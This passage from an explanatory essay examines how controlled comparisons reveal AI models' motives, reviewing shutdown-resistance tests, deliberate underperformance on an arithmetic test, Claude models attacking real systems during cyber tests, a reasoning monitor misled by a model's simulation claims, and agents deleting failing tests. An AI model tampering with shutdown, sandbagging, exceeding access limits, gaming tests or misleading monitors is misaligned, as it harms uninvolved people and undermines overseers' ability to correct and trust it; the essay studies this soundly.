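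*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post by the same group, lists three common problems with edited situations: side effects like this one, edits that don't fully remove a factor, and factors whose effects appear only after other factors are removed. It advises researchers to revise their edits repeatedly and combine them with other kinds of evidence. Reading the model's reasoning before and after an edit is probably the best way to catch a side effect, as it was here, but it works only if the model writes down what it is responding to. Researchers can still disagree about what an edit removed, as they did in the comments on *Why did my model do that?* about a related experiment on deliberate underperformance.

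### Factors that models mention and factors that move them

The gap between stated motives and measured effects extends beyond one model and one email. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system, such as an assistant for hospital emergency departments, and could first inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. The model often lost points for inspecting the evidence, too.

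Across 900 scenarios, the models inspected much more often when the possible problem was more serious. o3's inspection rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. The likelihood of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model, although the models weighed expected downsides against benefits in nearly all their explanations.

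Tafveez then changed one factor in each of a selection of decisions and checked whether the model's decision changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the changed factor. When he raised the likelihood of a problem to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this in 92% to 97% of its explanations, depending on the counting method, but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. When he described the evidence as a named report instead of miscellaneous background records, the four models changed 48% to 80% of their decisions but mentioned the new description in only 20% to 68% of explanations.

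The explanations were more reliable about the cost of inspection. Removing that cost changed 91% to 100% of the selected decisions, and the models' explanations mentioned it almost every time. Tafveez also notes that a changed number is easier to name than a changed description, so the models may not be especially poor at reporting the effects of framing. Mentioning a factor that didn't change the decision also doesn't make an explanation false, since the likelihood of a problem could have contributed without being decisive, but a reader would still want to know which factor could have changed the outcome.

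Some of these comparisons also changed more than one thing. The version with background records had to describe the likelihood and seriousness of problems in different words, because it contained no report. The most serious problem was bias against a protected group, which involved discrimination and legal liability as well as greater harm. A model that inspected more often when the problem was bias might have been responding to any of these three.

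Another edit affected GPT-5.5's behaviour only in some conditions. It warned GPT-5.5 that it would have to fix any problem it found, which might delay or cancel the launch. When inspecting didn't lose it any points, GPT-5.5 always inspected, with or without the warning. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, the warning raised its inspection rate from 33% to 55%. A tester who tried only the version without a points loss would have concluded that GPT-5.5 ignores such duties.

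The choice of cases mattered as much as the choice of edit. Tafveez selected decisions that a change might reverse, and he says the results show what a factor can do, not how often it does it. Across the full set of scenarios, changing how the prompt presented the evidence left 74% to 97% of matched cases unchanged. A developer who counted every scenario could therefore truthfully report that presentation rarely affects these models. A critic who counted only the scenarios in which the model was already close to switching its decision could truthfully report that presentation reversed about half or more of the decisions tested.

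## How has the choice of comparison shaped disputes about models' motives?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a few simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

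A model might tamper with a shutdown mechanism to survive or to finish the problems it was given. Both motives favour tampering over allowing the shutdown, so the behaviour alone can't show which one caused it. To distinguish them, researchers have to change something in the setup and run the model again, and they have disagreed about what to change.

### Shutdown during a maths test

Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models that had resisted, built a similar test. They ran Gemini 1,000 times in each condition and counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

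| Conditions | Gemini complied |
| --- | --- |
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of conditions, in 500 runs each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the resistance in this test came from unclear instructions. The models had been told to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which took priority. The researchers did not rule out a wish to survive, but thought the test provided little evidence of one.

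In the 93% of runs not included in the first row's 7%, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade's measure would not have counted those attempts, because it included only successful sabotage. When the researchers added the priority instruction, they also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from runs in which Gemini was already trying to comply.

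BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication by a participant who had a week to do it. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, against 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With DeepMind's instructions it never did. (A true rate of up to about 3% could fairly easily produce no cases in 100 runs.)

Palisade replied that it had tried a priority instruction too, and that this hadn't stopped the resistance in every model. It also said it had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, the explanation DeepMind's researchers had mainly argued against. One of its researchers had talked to one of DeepMind's, and they agreed that much of the behaviour came from something like a drive to finish the task.

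People also disagreed about what the models' situation resembled. One critic of DeepMind's account compared it to a maths quiz in which pupils have to let anyone who asks take their pen, so a pupil who hid the pen would be behaving oddly. A DeepMind researcher thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announced that picking up the key would end the game early, most players would suspect that the announcement was part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs in which Gemini had no instruction about shutdown and failed to comply, and in 89% of the much smaller number in which it had such an instruction and still failed to comply.

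### Removing a reason or adding one against

Two of DeepMind's changes produced full compliance, but they support different conclusions. Scheduling the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers removes one reason to resist, because the model has no work left to lose. Under the priority instruction, the shutdown still interrupts the work, but the model has a stronger reason not to resist.

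Suppose a model resists shutdown if its reasons for resisting total more points than its reasons for complying. Suppose also that the ordinary instruction to allow a shutdown counts for 4 points towards complying, and a priority instruction counts for 20. The table shows the margin in favour of resisting for three imaginary models under each condition.

| Model | Points for finishing the task | Points for surviving | Margin with ordinary instruction | Margin with priority instruction | Margin when shutdown follows the task |
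| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 | 0 | 2 | −14 | −4 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 2 | −14 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | −14 | −1 |

All three resist at first and all three comply with the priority instruction, although P doesn't care about surviving and Q cares about little else. In general, if an action is ahead by M points and a new instruction counts for k points against it, the new margin is

M − k.

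If k is large enough, the action stops no matter which reasons made up M. The experiment can therefore show that those reasons were weaker than the instruction, but not what they were.

DeepMind's result is still useful because it counts against these models having a survival drive strong enough to override any order, which would be far more dangerous than one that yields to a clear instruction. But the priority instruction made a weaker drive harder to detect. The researchers added the threat to wipe and replace the model while that instruction was in place, so in this example the threat had to make up 14 points before it could change anything. Adding the threat to the ordinary instruction, under which Gemini complied only 84% of the time, would have been a more sensitive test.

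Moving the shutdown to the end gives better evidence about motives because it separates Q from P and R, but it doesn't separate P from R. In R, the wish to finish and the wish to survive are both decisive, since the model complies if either is missing. R would therefore pass DeepMind's test even though it cares about both equally. To tell P from R, researchers would have to remove the threat to the model and keep the threat to its work, perhaps by announcing that the remaining problems will be deleted while the machine keeps running. If models tampered with the deletion just as often as with the shutdown, a wish to survive would explain little of the tampering.

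One critic made much the same objection to DeepMind's conclusion without the arithmetic. The critic argued that the models might have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but not thought this important enough to override an explicit order. A DeepMind researcher replied that a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is different from one that tries to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher said the results gave no evidence of the second, and that the first is much less worrying if developers can write limits in plain language and expect models to obey them. The critic doubted that developers could list every limit in advance, and argued that a model that concluded on each new task that shutdown would get in the way could be about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive. By this stage they agreed on most of the results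 and disagreed mainly about how much safety an effective instruction provides.

Palisade's reply also raised the problem that, with enough attempts, somebody can probably find wording that eliminates almost any bad behaviour, and perhaps wording that produces it. Readers therefore need to know how hard each side searched. Palisade said it first saw shutdown resistance on roughly the second thing it tried. Readers have to take its word for that, which is one reason to fix comparisons in advance.

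Palisade wants people to take AI's risks seriously, so it benefits from an alarming result. Google DeepMind makes one of the models concerned, so it benefits from a harmless explanation. But both published results that complicated their own accounts, and there is no evidence that either chose its comparisons to mislead.

### Doing badly on a test on purpose

Clarifying a model's instructions also seemed to settle a case of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated in the same post as the funding email. The model took an arithmetic test after reading in documentation that developers would not release a model that scored above 50%, and would retrain it to remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

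DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the researchers clarified what the user wanted, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. They concluded that the models had mostly taken the rule as an instruction to do badly, and that the test gave little or no evidence that either model cared about being released.

With a single clarifying sentence, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Stopping there would have made R1 look much guiltier than it did with the fuller clarification.

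The researchers tried not to add a reason against underperforming, so they did not tell the model to do its best, for instance. In one version, they put the rule in a changelog, a list of recent edits to the documentation. According to the changelog, the developers had removed the rule because models shouldn't see it during a test, although it still applied. The model therefore knew what a high score would lead to but had much less reason to read the rule as a request. In another version, the researchers left the rule in a longer document, marked it as for developers only, and deleted an opening sentence about finding out whether the model could be released. Each version eliminated o3's underperformance.

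This comes much closer to removing only one reason than the priority instruction did. But it may also add a reason to try harder, because a model that reads the changelog could infer that the developers want an undistorted score.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier and longer study of o3 objected in the post's comments. That study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, had varied the consequence of a high score. If o3 had simply mistaken the rule for an instruction, it should have made the same mistake when the consequence was unrelated to its own release or abilities, but it didn't underperform in those cases.

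One of the post's authors answered that the original prompt began with the sentence about whether the model could be released. A rule against releasing high scorers clashed with that sentence and so might have confused o3, while a rule about something else would not have. The objector then posted results from prompts without the sentence, with 200 runs for each combination. The unrelated consequences still produced no significant underperformance, but consequences for o3's release or abilities often did. The author accepted that this answered the point about the opening sentence. The authors also regretted the post's original conclusion, which had attributed both models' behaviour entirely to unclear instructions. They remained confident about R1 but said they had not investigated o3 rigorously.

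Neither side gave way on the changelog or the other clarified version. The objector thought people could almost always find a set of edits that made a bad behaviour disappear, and feared they would use it to explain away real misconduct. The author replied that the edits targeted only the suspected confusion. The authors had also developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 at the first attempt, so they couldn't have searched through dozens for one that worked on o3.

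The authors kept the consequences fixed and varied what the user seemed to want, while the objector's team did the reverse. In each experiment, the factor that varied mattered. We should expect this if o3 resembled model R, and underperformed only when it had something to lose from a high score and could also convince itself that the user wanted a low one. The objector suspected something similar, because models that reason at length often convince themselves that a convenient action is what the user wanted. If o3 does this, its motive is part of the reason it misreads the rule, so the misreading can't replace the motive as an explanation.

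They were also defending different claims. The earlier study claimed only that *some* of o3's underperformance came from wanting to avoid the consequences, while the post's author was asking whether there was strong evidence that this motive drove the behaviour. A rate of 0% after a clarification is a serious problem for the view that a wish to be released is enough on its own, but hardly a problem for the view that it contributes.

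Both sides had published work to defend. OpenAI, which makes o3, had the most to gain from the view that the model was confused.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

Developers investigating a real incident have a more direct interest in the answer. During cybersecurity tests, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems unrelated to the tests. Under the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In July 2026 Anthropic described three such incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

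That explanation makes the models look much better only if they would have stopped had they known the systems were real. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July claim because it had relied entirely on what Claude said it believed. The company had since replayed the incidents from shortly before the harmful actions, with various changes.

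| Model | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Mentioned this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but left its test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Plain statement that a system was live on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
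| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of replays, up from 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Further evidence that the company was real | Continued in about 67%, down from 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Continued in about 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Note from the user forbidding access | Never continued |

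Mythos 5 gave up its original route when it learned for certain that the system was real, but carried on when it acknowledged only that the system might be real. Anthropic published both findings and called it concerning that only an unambiguous statement had made the model change its route.

The plain statement and the reminder are different kinds of test, though they are easy to confuse. If a false belief in a simulation allowed Mythos 5 to act, the plain statement removes that belief. The reminder adds an order to keep to the systems named in the task, so it would stop an obedient model whatever it believed. Anthropic compared reminders at different distances rather than using them to test belief. It suspected that the model's own recent activity created momentum that soon outweighed the instruction, but the model might also just give more weight to whatever it has read most recently.

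Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and Anthropic concluded that its actions appeared to depend on a belief that it had permission. The notice and the user's note made a large difference to its behaviour. But both told the model that access was forbidden, so they added a prohibition as well as correcting any false belief. A model that never thought about permission and only obeyed explicit bans would have behaved in much the same way. Opus 4.7 may have been such a model, because it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

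In the original incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases, so the original record alone would give the misleading impression that it stops when it discovers that a target is real. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the situation was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off in 14% of cases. Inserting any text may therefore have had some effect, and 14% is a fairer baseline for these two results than 5.5%.

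Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems in the incident were real. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces came from real systems, while the original model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic took this as a sign of biased reasoning, but some of the gap was probably reasonable, because the original model had read that it had no internet access and the copies had not. Better evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, but in only 13% otherwise, even though the facts were the same.

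The model's explanation also misled new monitoring software that Anthropic was testing, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the July explanation, since a model that makes an honest mistake is easier to defend than one that disregards evidence. Its later report went against that interest, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. The company still believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right, but replays of cyberattack exercises can't test it.

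### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, when the model acted against uninvolved people during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

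UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why this had happened, using simulated versions of the test. In one comparison, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

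If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the target was simulated, telling it the target was real should have made some difference. It might not have believed the researchers, and it would have been right, since the replays were simulations. Its answers to direct questions make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because asking a model about harm may prompt it to consider something it ignores while working.

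This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement of reality made Mythos 5 abandon its route. The two organisations replayed different incidents and worded their statements differently, so both findings can be correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by writing that the test wasn't real.

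Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The old and new models differ in both, so the lower rate doesn't settle the question. In its own simulated version of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what they would do in a real one.

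Anthropic benefits if better training is the explanation, because it did the training. UK AISI had a stake in how the incident as a whole was explained, because it had deliberately tested the models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, as its *Incident Report* acknowledges. If people attribute the incident mostly to the model's character, they are less likely to attribute it to those decisions. UK AISI does address the subject, though, and says that a test environment should prevent harm however a model behaves.

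### Claims about what a model believed

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, in which they explain odd behaviour seen in testing. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) quote one such explanation, that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This describes only the model's view of what it did, but they point out that it is reassuring only because it suggests that the model wouldn't have bypassed the restriction if it had thought this was wrong. The claim therefore depends on a comparison that readers supply themselves and that the developer may never have tested.

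Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity can support such claims. Their software, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. Each investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments, with 30 responses to each version of the prompt. In one case, a model made a programming mistake because some inputs had misleading names.

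The researchers then gave an AI agent the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the first model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a response. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could generally see already. It almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

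This result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple, and a tool might do better with something like a deliberate attempt to deceive. The tools may also show that a model was thinking about concealment or suspected a test, which is worth knowing even if it doesn't establish why the model acted. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the tools as valuable, but they would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic, for which the result is unwelcome because the company uses these tools in its own system cards.

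The choice of comparison also affects Anthropic's account of Mythos 5. In the incident, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, one of the tools gave a description suggesting that the model registered the environment as real. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Even if the tool was right every time, it wouldn't show whether the model would have stopped had it taken the danger more seriously, and the replays are much better evidence about that.

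A model's assessment of its own conduct can also depend on how researchers ask about it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues questioned Kimi K2 Thinking after it had read the file containing the secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time, but never when they had it review the same run as an outside observer.

The comparison behind "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is also difficult to test. Telling the model that the bypass is forbidden and seeing whether it stops is not enough, because an order can stop a model that never cared whether the bypass was legitimate, as the notice may have done with Opus 4.7. A better test would make it clear from the circumstances that the restriction was intentional, without ordering the model to respect it. If the model still bypassed the restriction, its belief that this was legitimate would not have made the difference.

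## Does reporting many comparisons solve the problem?

If a developer can mislead a company with one comparison, the company could insist on seeing many. Whoever runs the tests would list every consideration that might have influenced the system. For each one, they would build comparisons that vary it, preferably while keeping everything else the same. They would then publish the result of every comparison, not only an average.

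For the coding agent that deleted a failing test, the list might include the difficulty of the bug, a deadline, the instruction to keep edits small, and whether a notice says a colleague will read the changes. An engineer would write an easy and a hard version of the bug, instructions with and without a deadline, and so on, then run the agent perhaps 100 times on each version. A developer who followed this procedure couldn't report only that the agent deletes tests when bugs are hard, because the same table would show the effect of the notice.

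### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Statisticians use the same remedy for a similar problem. Anyone analysing data has to decide which cases to leave out, how to measure things and which calculations to run. Several options are often defensible, but researchers tend to report only one or a few combinations. In a multiverse analysis, they run every reasonable combination and show the spread of results, often as a histogram. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recall in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that Gelman and others introduced the name in 2016 to criticise a study that linked women's fertility to their political attitudes. Their critique used between 120 and 210 versions of the analysis, and some researchers have since run billions.

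A specification curve also shows which choices produced which results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, plot the estimates in order of size and mark the choices behind each one underneath. They tested a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and most pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 gave statistically significant support. Critics had already published four letters in the journal, each arguing for different analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues note that critics could have chosen from nearly 1,700 analyses, and defenders of the claim from 37.

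Reporting many contrasts is only partly like running a multiverse analysis in statistics. A multiverse analysis suits arbitrary choices, such as exactly where to draw the line for an extreme case, so every version should answer the same question. If the answers differ, the finding is fragile. But each contrast answers a different question. Speed was decisive when supplier A beat B, and the commission was decisive when A beat C. Neither result casts doubt on the other. Rohrer and colleagues warn that when analyses don't all target the same quantity, it is unclear what the variation among them reveals. Readers therefore shouldn't treat a table of contrasts as a vote won by whichever reason is decisive most often.

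### Padding a report

A developer can exploit readers who treat the table as a vote. Suppose sixteen more suppliers make offers, and all pay the commission. Eight charge the same as A but deliver more slowly, and eight deliver as fast as A but charge more. Each scores 3 points less than A, so A still wins. The developer compares A with all twenty rivals and publishes every result.

| | Original four foils | All twenty foils |
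| --- | --- | --- |
| Foils against which speed is decisive | 1 | 9 |
| Foils against which price is decisive | 1 | 9 |
| Foils against which the commission is decisive | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of speed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average share of price | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average share of the commission | 2.5 | 0.5 |

No single consideration is decisive against D. The developer can now truthfully say that the commission decided only 5% of the comparisons. The commission's average share of A's lead has also gone from the largest of the three to the smallest. But the agent's rule hasn't changed, and we can't learn anything about the commission's influence from the new comparisons, because both options in each one pay it. By adding enough of them, the developer could bring the 5% as close to zero as it liked.

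A critic can also pad a report. Suppose the sixteen extra suppliers paid no commission and scored between 14 and 18 points for price and speed. A would beat all of them, but only because of its commission. The commission would then be decisive against 17 of the 20 foils.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) describes much the same danger in statistics. Suppose an analysis involves five choices, each between two options, one of which is better justified. Only one of the 32 possible combinations, or about 3%, uses the better option every time. The average over all 32 may then be nearly meaningless, although the large number of combinations makes it look authoritative.

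The number of comparisons matters less than whether they vary the suspected factor. A report can show this by grouping its comparisons by what differs between the two sides. Of the twenty rivals, only C and D differ from A on commission. Commission was decisive only against C, so the useful figure is one in two comparisons. The other eighteen belong in the groups for speed and price, where they are good evidence.

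Even one in two understates the commission's role, because speed hid it in the comparison with D. An auditor could add a comparison that removes only A's commission, and the order would then go to C.

### Varying factors in combination

Changing one factor at a time can still miss two reasons when either is enough to produce the behavior without the other. A factorial design addresses this by testing every combination of the factors. The funding-email tests on Kimi K2.5 included a small factorial design. Moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosures by 5 points with the sentence about investor materials and by 16 points without it. The average of these, 10.5 points, is the main effect of the country. The difference between them, 11 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the country depends on the sentence.

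The number of runs in a full design grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 conditions, or 6,400 runs at 100 runs per condition. Ten factors would need 102,400. But every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor, because half the runs have each setting. With only 700 runs, an engineer could test the original situation and six single changes 100 times each, which compares 100 runs with 100 for each factor. Spreading the 700 runs over all 64 conditions would compare about 350 with 350, which roughly halves the chance error.

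An investigator of a particular incident may want to know what effect the notice about a colleague would have had in the situation that actually arose, not its average effect over 32 pairs of situations. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) lists this distinction among the things to consider before choosing a design, along with the number of conditions and which effects the design will mix together.

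Effects get mixed together when experimenters save money by running only some of the combinations, in what statisticians call a fractional design. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes an experiment on the stability of a chemical product, with four factors but only eight runs instead of sixteen. Write the two settings of each factor as +1 and −1, and call the factors w, x, y and z. The experimenters ran all eight combinations of w, x and y, and set the fourth factor by the rule

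z = w × x × y.

Since y × y is always 1, y × z = w × x. An interaction between the last two factors therefore looks exactly like one between the first two, and these eight runs can't show which is responsible.

The savings can be very large. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)* tested eight nutrients with 16 diets instead of 256, while keeping the effect of each nutrient separate from the two-way interactions. For the six-factor test of the coding agent, the usual options would be these:

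| Design | Conditions | Runs | What it can't tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 64 | 6,400 | Nothing |
| Half | 32 | 3,200 | Two-way interactions from four-way ones |
| Quarter | 16 | 1,600 | Each two-way interaction from at least one other |
| Eighth | 8 | 800 | Single factors from two-way interactions |

SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that generates such designs, recommends keeping all two-way interactions separate if resources allow. Otherwise, it suggests at least separating them from the single factors and running further experiments if an ambiguous interaction turns up. It warns that the smallest designs offer no protection against interactions.

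That warning matters here because masking is an interaction. Suppose the coding agent deletes the test if the bug is hard or if nobody will check its work, and deadlines have no effect on whether it does. Three factors give eight conditions, but the engineer runs only four.

| Bug | Someone will check | Deadline | Agent deletes the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard | Yes | No | Yes |
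| Easy | No | No | Yes |
| Easy | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent deleted the test in both conditions without a deadline but in only one of the two with a deadline, so the engineer would conclude that deadlines halve the deletions. If the engineer had run the other four conditions instead, deadlines would have seemed to double them. A developer and a critic could each publish all their results from a standard, balanced design and reach opposite conclusions about a factor that has no effect.

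### Twelve factors and 23 models

The UK AI Security Institute tried this approach on a large scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers built eleven test environments that each gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", such as acting on its own against people's intentions. In one, an assistant choosing which messages a chief executive should see could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about an AI system.

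The researchers varied twelve factors and called six of them strategic because theories of misaligned AI predict that an AI pursuing its own goals would respond to them.

| Strategic factor | Settings | Other factor | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions give the model a goal | 2 | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour | 5 |
| People's goals conflict with the model's | 2 | Instructions about acting independently | 5 |
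| Threat to replace or restrict an AI | 3 | Instructions about how to reason | 6 |
| People will review its actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant material | 2 |
| The unsanctioned action would work | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Privacy of its written reasoning | 8 | Label for its written reasoning | 8 |

These settings give 7,372,800 combinations for a single model in a single environment. The researchers therefore drew the settings at random, independently for each factor, and fitted a statistical model in which

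odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

The odds are the number of runs with the behaviour for every run without it. The term b sets the starting level for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. A setting therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount wherever it occurs. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 10%, or 33% to about 50%. The researchers estimated these terms with Bayesian methods, which start from a vague assumption about each effect and revise it using the data.

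UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that four factors had the largest effects: having a goal, a conflict over goals, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. A goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, it raised the rate in 92% of cases. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply calculating how to get results. But the researchers signalled this factor more subtly than goal conflict, and don't know whether the models noticed it.

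A company that saw only the effects of instructions might think its model misbehaved because nobody had told it not to, while someone who saw only the effects of goal conflict might think the model was working against its users. The study makes it hard to defend either explanation as complete, which is an advantage over a single comparison.

The overall summary is less informative. Strategic factors accounted for about half of what the twelve factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 AI models with enough data. Järviniemi and colleagues calculated this share as a Shapley value, which divided the improvement in the statistical model's fit between the two groups of factors. But UK AISI acknowledges that other factors might have produced a different split. Adding another influential instruction to the other group would probably make the AI models look less strategic, even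 though the models themselves hadn't changed.

The results also depended on the choice of environments. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from an environment in which a user asks an assistant to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost never disobeyed without a goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned, though they thought the reason might be benign. When they excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models.

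### Too many results to read

Full reports require a lot of work from readers. Rohrer and colleagues fear that people who see hundreds or thousands of results will usually misinterpret them. Readers may fall for the "illusion of probability", assuming that the most common result is the likeliest to be right. Padding a report with contrasts exploits this assumption. With so many results, some will also look striking by chance. Full reports are also harder to criticize, since each of several hundred analyses may have its own flaw. Interactive displays let readers select the analyses they consider justified, but they help only readers who are willing to do that work.

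Most people will therefore rely on a summary, and whoever writes it has to decide how to group and weight the results. A developer could put "nobody will review the agent's actions" and "nobody will read its reasoning" under one heading, monitoring. If the first had a large effect and the second had none, the average would look modest. Honest researchers face similar decisions. Several of the environments in *Propensity Inference* were variations on the same story, so Järviniemi and colleagues gave each of n variations a weight of 1/√n. They called this "somewhat unprincipled" but preferred it to letting the most heavily sampled environments dominate. The weights can matter a good deal, because results can differ widely even between variations. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one version of an office story and in none of 1,448 runs in another.

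Publishing every comparison also doesn't settle arguments over which ones to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same three datasets on teenagers. One team concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small. The other disputed some of the first team's decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

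UK AISI published its code and transcripts, so anyone who dislikes its groupings can try others. A company that buys a purchasing agent will rarely get that much information, but it could ask the developer to list every known difference between the two sides of each comparison. That would make padding much easier to spot.

### Reasons nobody listed

Nobody can deliberately vary a consideration they haven't thought of. A company that has never heard of the commission would list price, speed and perhaps reliability, and its report could include every combination of these without mentioning the commission.

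Järviniemi and colleagues checked how much of the behaviour their list of twelve factors explained. For a few models and environments, they repeated the same combinations of settings 30 times to estimate how predictable the behaviour could be. The twelve factors, together with others specific to each environment, explained on average about half of the explainable variation. In many cases, the twelve alone explained much less. For example, one model, gpt-oss-120b, had to review records of other AI runs for cheating. Its behaviour apparently depended heavily on which records the software happened to select, which the analysis did not include as a factor.

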